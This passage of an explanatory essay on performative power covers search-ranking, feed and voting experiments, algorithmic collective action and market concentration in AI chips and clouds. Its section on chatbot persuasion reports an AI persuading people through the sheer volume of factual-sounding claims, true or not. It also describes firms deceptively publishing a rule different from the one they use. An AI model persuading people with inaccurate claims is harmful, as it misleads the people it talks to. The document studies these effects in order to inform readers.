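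This reasoning assumes that people react to the rule the firm really uses. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank publishes a simple credit rule, borrowers adapt to it, and the bank then uses a different rule to decide on loans. Being able to choose two rules cannot leave the bank worse off, since it could still use the same rule for both purposes, and the researchers show that it can do better. They also consider a firm that limits its deception because customers might leave or damage its reputation, and find that this self-restraint does not protect users enough. The argument holds only if people keep believing the published rule, which is more likely with a mortgage, taken out once or twice in a lifetime, than with something they buy often, such as a bus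 fare.

### How competition and outside options matter

Hardt and colleagues also modelled where this power comes from. In their model, people want a firm to accept them and can change their records to meet its rule, but doing so takes effort. They will make that effort as long as they wouldn't be better off going elsewhere. If a loan is worth £500 to a shopkeeper who has no alternative, the bank can get up to £500 worth of effort out of her. If a credit union offers her something worth £400, the bank can get only £100 worth. A firm whose service is no better than the outside option has no performative power in this model, even if it is a monopoly.

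A monopoly that sets a single rule for everyone can't push each person to the limit, because some applicants already meet the rule and others are too far from it to try. The firm has the most power when it can set a separate requirement for each person. Prediction can strengthen steering in this way, since a firm that knows its customers well can judge how much to ask of each.

When two firms compete, this power can fall to zero. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans and require the same credit score. Neither can accept lower scores without losing money. If one demands higher scores, its applicants go to the other instead of making an extra effort to qualify. This resembles the classic result in economics in which two sellers of identical goods compete the price down to cost.

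Real customers rarely switch so easily. In the model, the services are perfect substitutes and people lose nothing by leaving, which is not true of a social network that all of a person's friends use. Hardt and colleagues also note that firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. The number of firms therefore matters less than whether a person who dislikes one firm's rule can find a different rule elsewhere.

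### Moving a search result down one place

Researchers studied rankings first because the effect of a position on a page is fairly easy to isolate. Hardt and colleagues reused an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance. Advertisements in the second slot got about 0.023 clicks per appearance, so the move raised clicks by 21%.

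*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged the results of their ordinary Google and Bing searches. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each search, so any difference in clicks between arrangements came from the order of the results and not their quality. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months and needed no cooperation from either company.

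Google's top result lost 42% of its clicks on average when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it was moved down two. The loss was 66% when the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes on searches where Google normally shows them. The effects on Bing were larger but less certain, because the volunteers rarely used it.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 searchers click the top result. If moving it down one place cut its clicks by 42%, about 23 would still click it, so Google's performative power over clicks on that result would be at least 0.17. The true figure could be higher because Google can do far more than swap neighbouring results, for instance by dropping a site altogether. The study's weakness is its small group of volunteers, who agreed to install research software and may not search as other people do. It also measured clicks only on single searches,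 whereas if Google ranked poor results first for years, its users might learn to scroll further or go elsewhere.

The experiment bears on a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had pushed rival services down the page, often by several places, and put its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose that regulators use their method to measure such effects independently. Losing half their visitors could ruin the rival services, even though no shopper had changed her mind.

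### Voting and the news feed

Facebook ran the best-known early experiment on political behaviour on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Robert Bond and colleagues described it in the 2012 paper *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*. Nearly all adult American users who logged in that day saw a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. About 600,000 people saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder.

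The researchers checked public voting records for about six million of these users. The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without them had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that Facebook's message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. The indirect figure depends on more assumptions. Facebook aimed the message at everybody, so neither party had an obvious advantage. In 2014, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that a company could show such a message only to people likely to vote for its preferred candidate, without outsiders noticing.

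Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to test whether Facebook and Instagram feeds change opinions. In one experiment, published in 2023 as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months for some of the more than 20,000 volunteers on each network. These people spent much less time on the sites. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. In a companion experiment on Facebook, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

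These results are good evidence against the idea that Facebook's ordinary feed was rapidly polarising its users, but weaker evidence about what Meta could do if it tried to influence them. Neither feed in the first experiment was designed to persuade anyone. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily adjusted its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison was not with its normal feed.

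Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in opinion. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported the first in 2025, in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. Like the search experiment, the experiment used a browser extension, so the researchers did not need X's permission. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount.

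In the second experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including policy priorities and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. They did not change their party or become more hostile to the other side. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

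Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This may help explain the 2020 results. Guess and colleagues only switched an algorithm off for people who had used it for years, so their test could have missed effects it had already had. The experiment on X does not show that Elon Musk, who owns the company, intended the shift, but by Dahl's measure X would have power over its users whether or not he did.

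### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot can compose an argument for the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

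| Persuader | Increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

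The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true. People could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

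In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6p per person on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3p. The experiment measured real behaviour, though giving away part of a £1 windfall is much easier than, say, changing a vote.

Most of the effect did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the first three studies again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them re-rated the proposals. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

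An effect of 1.9 points is notable so long after 15 minutes of typing. But the participants were paid and had agreed to the conversation. A campaign would have to find people willing to read long messages from a chatbot, and they may already be the people who care most about politics. The results also apply only to text between strangers. A friend or a canvasser at the door might be more persuasive than the same words on a screen.

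### Why clicks move more than beliefs

When someone searches for a plumber and the first two results suit her equally well, she loses little by taking the first, so the ranking can determine which plumber gets the job. Her opinion on immigration is harder to change because it rests on years of experience, conversation and reading, and a feed supplies only part of that. Even if a post changes her view, other people and events will probably change it back. The experiments also measured clicks immediately, whereas the most useful results on opinion came weeks or months later.

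A firm can therefore have great power over who gets customers but little over what those customers want, which answers some of Zuboff's fears. But newspapers and campaigners also need people to find them. Over many years, a ranking might affect opinion by determining which of them can afford to continue, and an experiment lasting a few weeks would not detect that.

A small effect on opinion can change the result of a close election. If 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 100,000, persuading just over 50,000 of her supporters to switch sides, about half a per cent of all voters, would reverse the result. A chatbot that had long conversations with a tenth of the voters would need to move a net total of just over 5% of them to the trailing candidate. If it reached only one voter in a hundred, it would need to move more than half of them.

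The effects measured in the experiments do not translate directly into votes. A shift of 1.9 points in agreement with a policy does not mean that 1.9% of people change their vote. Effects on turnout are easier to convert. Suppose the trailing candidate has 7.5 million potential supporters and a social network shows a reminder to vote to all of them and nobody else. If the reminder had the same direct effect as Facebook's, it would bring in about 29,000 votes. That would not overturn a lead of 100,000, but it would have been more than enough in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

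A firm with a small effect on everyone therefore has real but unreliable power over elections. It can change the winner only when the result is close, and it may not know in advance where that will be. Rivals with similar tools will cancel part of its effect. This is much less than control of a society, though most voters would worry if one company could tip even an occasional election.

A message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A message that changes 1 mind in 1,000 will change 1,000 minds if it reaches a million people, while one that is three times as persuasive will change only 300 if it reaches 100,000. The owner of a large feed might therefore have more influence than the owner of the most persuasive model, unless hundreds of millions of people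 consult that model too.

Persuasive AI might also spread influence more widely. A small charity could afford advocacy that only its richest rivals can buy today. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a dispute rely on the same few models, power could pass to the companies that supply them. Even if all users had equal access, those companies could still decide which positions their models will argue for.

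### When users coordinate their data

People supply the data that models learn from, so they can try to steer the models in return. They can withhold their data, which is called a data strike, or change it on purpose. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, a 2023 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, presents a formal theory of such efforts.

Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 old loan files, which include each shop's description of itself. One hundred shopkeepers who repaid their loans agree to put the same odd phrase in their descriptions. The phrase occurs in only 20 other files, and half of those shops defaulted. Of the 120 files with the phrase, 110 (about 92%) belong to shops that repaid. A model that picks up the phrase will rate the next applicant who uses it more favorably. If the phrase had already occurred in 2,000 other files, half of them from shops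 that defaulted, the same 100 people would have raised the repayment rate among files with the phrase only from 50% to about 52%. A small group can therefore have a large effect if it finds a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

Hardt and his co-authors tested this idea on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing website, training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify people's skills. They found that a very small fraction of users could have considerable control over what the model learned. However, a platform that discovers the signal can delete it. In the lender's case, shopkeepers who expect to default could also copy the phrase, and it would soon stop predicting repayment.

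Some workers have tried something similar without any theory. In a campaign called #DeclineNow, American delivery drivers urged one another to refuse low-paying orders from the app DoorDash, hoping its software would respond by offering more. But a driver who accepted these orders would earn money that day and still benefit if the others succeeded. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) links this problem, known as free-riding, to the economist Mancur Olson's work on why groups often fail to act in their common interest. Firms face less of this problem because their managers can decide for the whole firm.

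Groups can also reduce each other's success. In the experiments of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group acted on the same model, even if neither intended to harm the other. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues show how a group can calculate limits on its likely success while knowing only part of what the others are doing. They tested these limits on simulations and census data, not on a live platform. All this work shows that users can influence a model, but not that they can do so regularly against a firm that notices and responds.

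### Software that shops around

People could also weaken a platform's hold by comparing it with its rivals, but doing so for every purchase is usually too much trouble. A software agent could do it for them. In the model of performative power, the agent would improve users' outside options and so reduce what any one platform could demand of them. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent have simulated markets with such agents.

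*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate shoppers, their agents and the platforms. The requests come from real Amazon purchase histories, and each has a known item that the real customer bought and liked. That item was among the candidates about 20% of the time when the simulated shopper went to one of six platforms at random, and nearly 90% of the time when an agent asked all six. Much of this gap follows from the simulation's settings, which put most items on only one or two platforms.

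A third of the platforms then described their products in confident, one-sided language, and these platforms took between 73% and 78% of the top places in the agents' rankings. When each agent kept a record of whether a platform's past claims had matched its user's experience, those platforms' share fell to between 36% and 41%. Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 made the item the customer had liked more likely to be among the candidates, but the simulated shopper bought it less often, by about 13 percentage points. The agent still recommended only three items, and more candidates were competing for those places.

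*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem mathematically. If agents have no memory, every platform can claim that its product is a perfect match, and no single platform gains by being more honest, so the agent might as well choose at random. The paper proposes that the agent estimate how much each platform has exaggerated before and subtract that amount from the platform's new claims. If a platform always claims 0.9 for things worth 0.5, an agent with the paper's settings would subtract 0.08 after one purchase, about 0.14 after two, and about 0.36 after ten, approaching the true exaggeration of 0.4.

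The agent can learn about a platform only by buying from it, so each additional platform means more purchases that may turn out badly. In a synthetic market with 16 platforms, users were worse off on average after 64 rounds than if they had stayed with their original platform. After 4,096 rounds they were better off by an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a third were still worse off. Completing 4,096 rounds would take 79 years at one purchase a week, or about seven months at twenty short videos a day.

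In markets built from Amazon data, the agents' memory again reduced the harm from exaggeration, but users did not clearly gain from leaving their original platform. These platforms differed less in what they could offer, so there was less to gain from searching. When the researchers estimated the products' value from customers' ratings instead of from how closely the products matched a request, the average gain became positive. Neither paper tested real shoppers or measured how far agents would reduce a platform's performative power.

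Platforms could also refuse to deal with the agents, or answer them less helpfully than they answer people. If most people in a country used the same agent, sellers would compete for its recommendations as they compete for a place in Google's results today, and its developer could redirect trade across every platform at once. A user could escape this only if she could switch agents and take with her the record of which platforms had misled her.

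## Measurements of who owns the chips, clouds, data and models

People can leave a platform or a lender only if somebody else can supply the same service, and every supplier needs computers. The premise that only a few own the chips, clouds, data and models is easier to check than the argument's other premises, because companies report their sales and researchers can count chips. The supply chain runs from the machines that make chips, through factories, chip designs and data centres, to training data, models and the products that reach users. Some of these layers have one supplier, while others have a dozen. The value of a large market share to its owner also depends on how long customers would need to replace what the owner supplies.

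### Machines, factories and designs

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, so its market share is 100% by any method. Reuters reported in *How China built its "Manhattan Project" to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that Chinese engineers had finished a prototype early that year which produced extreme ultraviolet light but no working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype to commercial chips.

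The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Among companies that make chips to other firms' designs, TSMC earned 71% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and Samsung about 7%, according to the research firm TrendForce. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher, since the total includes cheap chips for cars and washing machines. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. A newcomer without TSMC's experience would presumably need longer.

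Nvidia leads in chip design. Researchers measure the capacity of different chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, by comparing how many simple calculations each can perform per second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated the world total at 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch's note *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts Nvidia's share of this total at more than 60%.

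Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the world total. Google says it took 15 months to design the first TPU and get it running in its data centres. A rich buyer can therefore replace Nvidia's chips for its own work within a few years, though it still needs TSMC to make the replacements. Switching is harder for a small company whose software depends on Nvidia's programming tools.

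### Who owns the data centres, and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 25%. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any of the leading American owners, and their share had fallen.

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI starts with the chipmakers' sales and divides them among buyers. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' reports and the buyers' spending to estimate how much each one bought. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors partly own some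 of the data centres it attributes to technology companies.

Owning chips and using them are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they run. Google owned about 5 million H100s' worth, but it rents much of this to customers and uses more for search and advertising, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only a part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest American developers were using in December 2025:

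| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then if installation takes three months, which would give the five developers 38%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and their share is roughly half. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements.

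The owner can even be a competitor of the user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for up to 15 billion dollars a year. xAI can presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it, but that does not let it decide how Anthropic's models answer questions.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bóxī Wú distinguish three ways a country can have some control over AI computing: the data centre is on its territory, one of its companies runs the data centre, or one of its companies designed the chips. A country can have the first without the other two. Using data from this Oxford group, the New York Times reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those open to outside customers. That percentage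 is a share of sites, so a small data centre counts as much as a huge one.

### Data, models and users

Market shares in training data are hard to measure because developers rarely disclose what they have. Much of the text is available to anyone. Stefan Baack found in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a study for Mozilla, that at least 30 of 47 language models had used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages kept by a small non-profit. But website owners have begun to restrict access. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that in a single year website owners had barred AI developers' software from more than a quarter of the most important sources in one popular collection.

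Records of what people search for, buy or repay are much harder to replace than web pages. A rival to the town's bank could copy its scoring formula in an afternoon, but would need years of lending to build comparable loan records.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has a financial interest in such a result, and market shares change quickly. A business whose software sends text to a model and gets text back can often switch suppliers in days, though it has to retest everything.

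Distribution changes more slowly. A US court found in 2024 that Google handled nearly 90% of American web searches, and that in 2021 it had paid 26.3 billion dollars, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine. Users can change the default in a minute, but Google evidently expected most of them not to. OpenAI, however, built a rival channel within three years and now serves around a billion users.

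### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition regulators summarise a market's shares in one number by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives more weight to large firms. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. If a town had five lenders of equal size, the index would be 2,000. If one of them had 60% of the market and the others 10% each, it would be 4,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800.

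The cloud market makes a good worked example. Synergy Research Group adds up what businesses spend on rented computing and on software platforms that run on it. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives its worldwide shares:

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 (%) | Share, Q3 2026 (%) | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29 | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 19 | 361 |
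| Google | 13 | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Oracle | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | | 2 each | 12 in all |
| Twelve others | | about 1 each | about 12 in all |

The squared market shares add up to 1,358. Firms with less than 1% each hold the remaining tenth of the market, and together they can add at most 10 points. The index is therefore about 1,360, the same as for a market of about seven equal firms. It fell during the year because Google gained on the leader, although the top three's combined share barely changed. The five largest firms contributed 1,435 points in 2025 and 1,325 in 2026.

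Measured concentration depends heavily on which market is chosen. In Britain, AWS and Microsoft each have between 30% and 40% of cloud spending, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). Those two shares alone contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the concentration index. The worldwide total includes Alibaba's sales in China, which do little to widen a British hospital's choice of suppliers.

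The index can also depend on which owners we count as one. Counted separately, the five American owners of AI compute add a little over 1,100 points. If they all had to follow orders from Washington, they would count as one owner with 71% of the world total, and the index would be above 5,000. People who fear a company's power and people who fear a government's can therefore draw different conclusions from the same ownership figures.

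### Several monopolies and no one in command

ASML has a monopoly, TSMC a near-monopoly and Nvidia a lead, but the three firms are based in different countries and each needs the others, so their dominance doesn't show that any one party is in control. ASML cannot build its machines without mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in California, and its reliance on the Californian parts gives the American government a say in where the machines go. TSMC would make far less money without Nvidia's orders. Nvidia depends on a handful of customers for half of its data-centre revenue, and several of them design chips to replace Nvidia's.

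Suppose a machine maker, a chip factory and a cloud company are each the only one of their kind, and together they earn £120 million a year. They would earn none of it if any one of them dropped out. Under the Shapley rule from the café model, each gets £40 million. If a second cloud company can do the same job, the two cloud companies get £10 million each, and the machine maker and the factory get £50 million each. Competition in the cloud layer has moved £20 million a year to the two layers without competition, but still no company can dictate what the others do.

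A chokepoint is a supplier that others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Its owner can demand other things from them by threatening to cut them off. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, could insist that a chip factory refuse certain customers, and the factory might agree if obeying would hurt it less than losing the machines. The strength of the threat depends on which side can hold out longer. A factory that stops receiving new machines can run its old ones for years, whereas a software company cut off by its cloud provider may have to stop operating the same day. ASML's threat therefore often takes longer to do damage than a cloud provider's, even though ASML has a larger share of its market.

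One party could still control the whole chain by buying successive layers or by having legal authority over the firms that own them. Google has gone furthest through ownership, with its own chips, data centres, models, search engine and phone software, although TSMC manufactures the chips. Governments rely on legal authority, and several have already tried to use control of a chokepoint to give orders.

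### What pushes towards fewer owners

A leading model costs a great deal to build and very little to copy. If a company spends £1 billion on building one and £1 a year on serving each customer, its first-year cost is £11 per customer with 100 million customers and £101 with 10 million. The larger firm can charge a price that would ruin the smaller one. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how this feeds on itself: compute produces better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute. (This Marciniak is a physicist in Gdańsk, and not the researcher who interviewed police officers.)

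Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In the same article, Epoch imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and that their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration and expects the trend to run into the limits of chip production, because the two companies cannot outgrow the world's supply for long.

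Owning several layers also helps a firm keep customers. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the British competition regulator found Microsoft charges more for its software when customers run it on AWS or Google's cloud than on its own. A firm that does this can win customers who would have preferred a rival's cloud. Marciniak also points out that several competing models may run on the same provider's machines, just as the town's lenders might all buy their scores from one firm.

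Developers can also keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to chosen partners. Market share doesn't measure this, because a model that nobody can buy has no sales. A firm that used such a model to design its next products would have an advantage that outsiders might not notice until the products appeared.

### What pushes towards more owners

The price of AI output of a given quality has fallen very fast. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that using a model as good as the original ChatGPT on one standard test cost 20 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The town's bank can now afford analysis that only a large firm could have bought a few years ago. But this does not make the underlying technology cheap to own. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI were taking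 so much of the supply.

TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) lists half a dozen young companies that rent out AI chips and are growing faster than most established companies. Synergy's chief analyst sees them as both partners and competitors of the big three.

Open-weight models may matter more than either. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. The lag is the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open model that scores as well on an index of many tests. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Chinese firms have about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet they have stayed within months of firms with many times as much. They may have had help from rented or smuggled chips, and from copying the outputs of American models. Even so,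 owning the most chips seems only loosely linked to having the only good model.

Epoch's measure of the lag compares published models, so the gap to models that developers have not released could be larger. It also relies on test scores, and a model can match another's scores but be less reliable at long or unfamiliar tasks.

### Whether four months matters

Most businesses, such as a local bank, can manage without the very best model. By this reasoning, Goldfarb's expectation that AI will spread widely looks sound.

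A four-month lag matters a great deal when the first to act takes everything. Someone who finds a flaw in a bank's software can empty the accounts before the bank has a tool good enough to find the flaw. A trader or a patent applicant may need only a day's lead. The lag would also matter if the leader could use it to move further ahead, for instance by using its models for research on their successors. The gap might then grow from four months to eight even if the followers never slowed down.

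Running a model requires chips as well as the weights. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 13 chips just to load the model and would in practice use 16. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, 16 cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. That would be a noticeable expense for a lender with a few hundred shops, but not for a national bank.

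Such a lender can still benefit from the open model without renting chips by the year, because dozens of companies can host it and charge by the word. Competition stops them from charging much more than the model costs to run. The developer cannot withdraw the model or change its behaviour, so the lender no longer depends on the developer. It still depends on data centres, and the big cloud companies are among the hosts. A country under a chip embargo would gain less, because it could download the weights but might have too few machines to serve its population.

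Smaller open models reduce even that dependence. Epoch found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing about $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. The card's owner needs nobody's permission to run them, but is limited to the work one machine can do. A government or firm with a million chips can run a million copies of the same model, and for tasks such as reading everyone's messages, the number of copies matters more than the quality of each.

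### Rules meant to make leaving easier

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider, according to a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The CMA found several obstacles to switching, though customer satisfaction could also explain some of the low rate. Providers charge "egress fees" when a customer moves data out, differences between their services force customers to rewrite software, and staff trained on one system have to learn another. OVHcloud, a French competitor, told the CMA that the technical differences were the biggest obstacle because overcoming them takes so much work.

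The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to reduce these costs. Cloud providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027 they may not charge for switching. A hospital that switches would still have to retrain its engineers.

The Digital Markets Act instead puts special duties on a few very large firms, which it calls gatekeepers. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed adding AWS and Microsoft's Azure to the list, though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*). It said the two firms' AI tools had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November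 that a final decision was due within weeks. If designated, the firms would then have six months to comply with rules that require their services to work with others' and bar them from favouring their own products. AWS objected that competition in Europe was healthy, and Microsoft objected that regulators were ignoring Google's growth, which the cloud figures partly confirm.

The Commission has enforced the law against other services, fining Apple 500 million euros, Meta 200 million and Google 890 million, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026).

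Britain has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft. A CMA inquiry group had recommended considering binding rules for both firms, but in March 2026 the CMA accepted their commitments to reduce egress fees and make the two clouds work together better. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) notes that these include extending the standards of the EU's Data Act to British customers, so an EU law has changed terms outside the EU. Six months later the CMA found that both firms had cut their fees but still had more to do, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would also bring Microsoft's business software under the regulator's stricter regime.

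Fees did fall, but lowering them was meant to get customers to switch providers, and fees are only one obstacle to leaving. AWS's falling market share doesn't show that customers are switching. Its revenue rose by 39% over the same year, from $33 billion to $46 billion, while the whole market grew by 55%. Its share could have fallen because most new spending went to rivals, even if no customer left AWS.

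Telephones offer better evidence that such rules can work. Until 1993, American businesses could not keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. Brian Viard (2007) found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* that AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included these numbers as the change approached. The rule helped even customers who stayed, because AT&T had to consider that they might leave. But moving a number is far simpler than moving a hospital's records and the software that reads them.

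A rule can also concentrate a market by accident. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made firms liable for how they and their suppliers handle personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, measuring audiences and similar tasks. They report that within a week of the law taking effect, websites had cut the number of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and an index of concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

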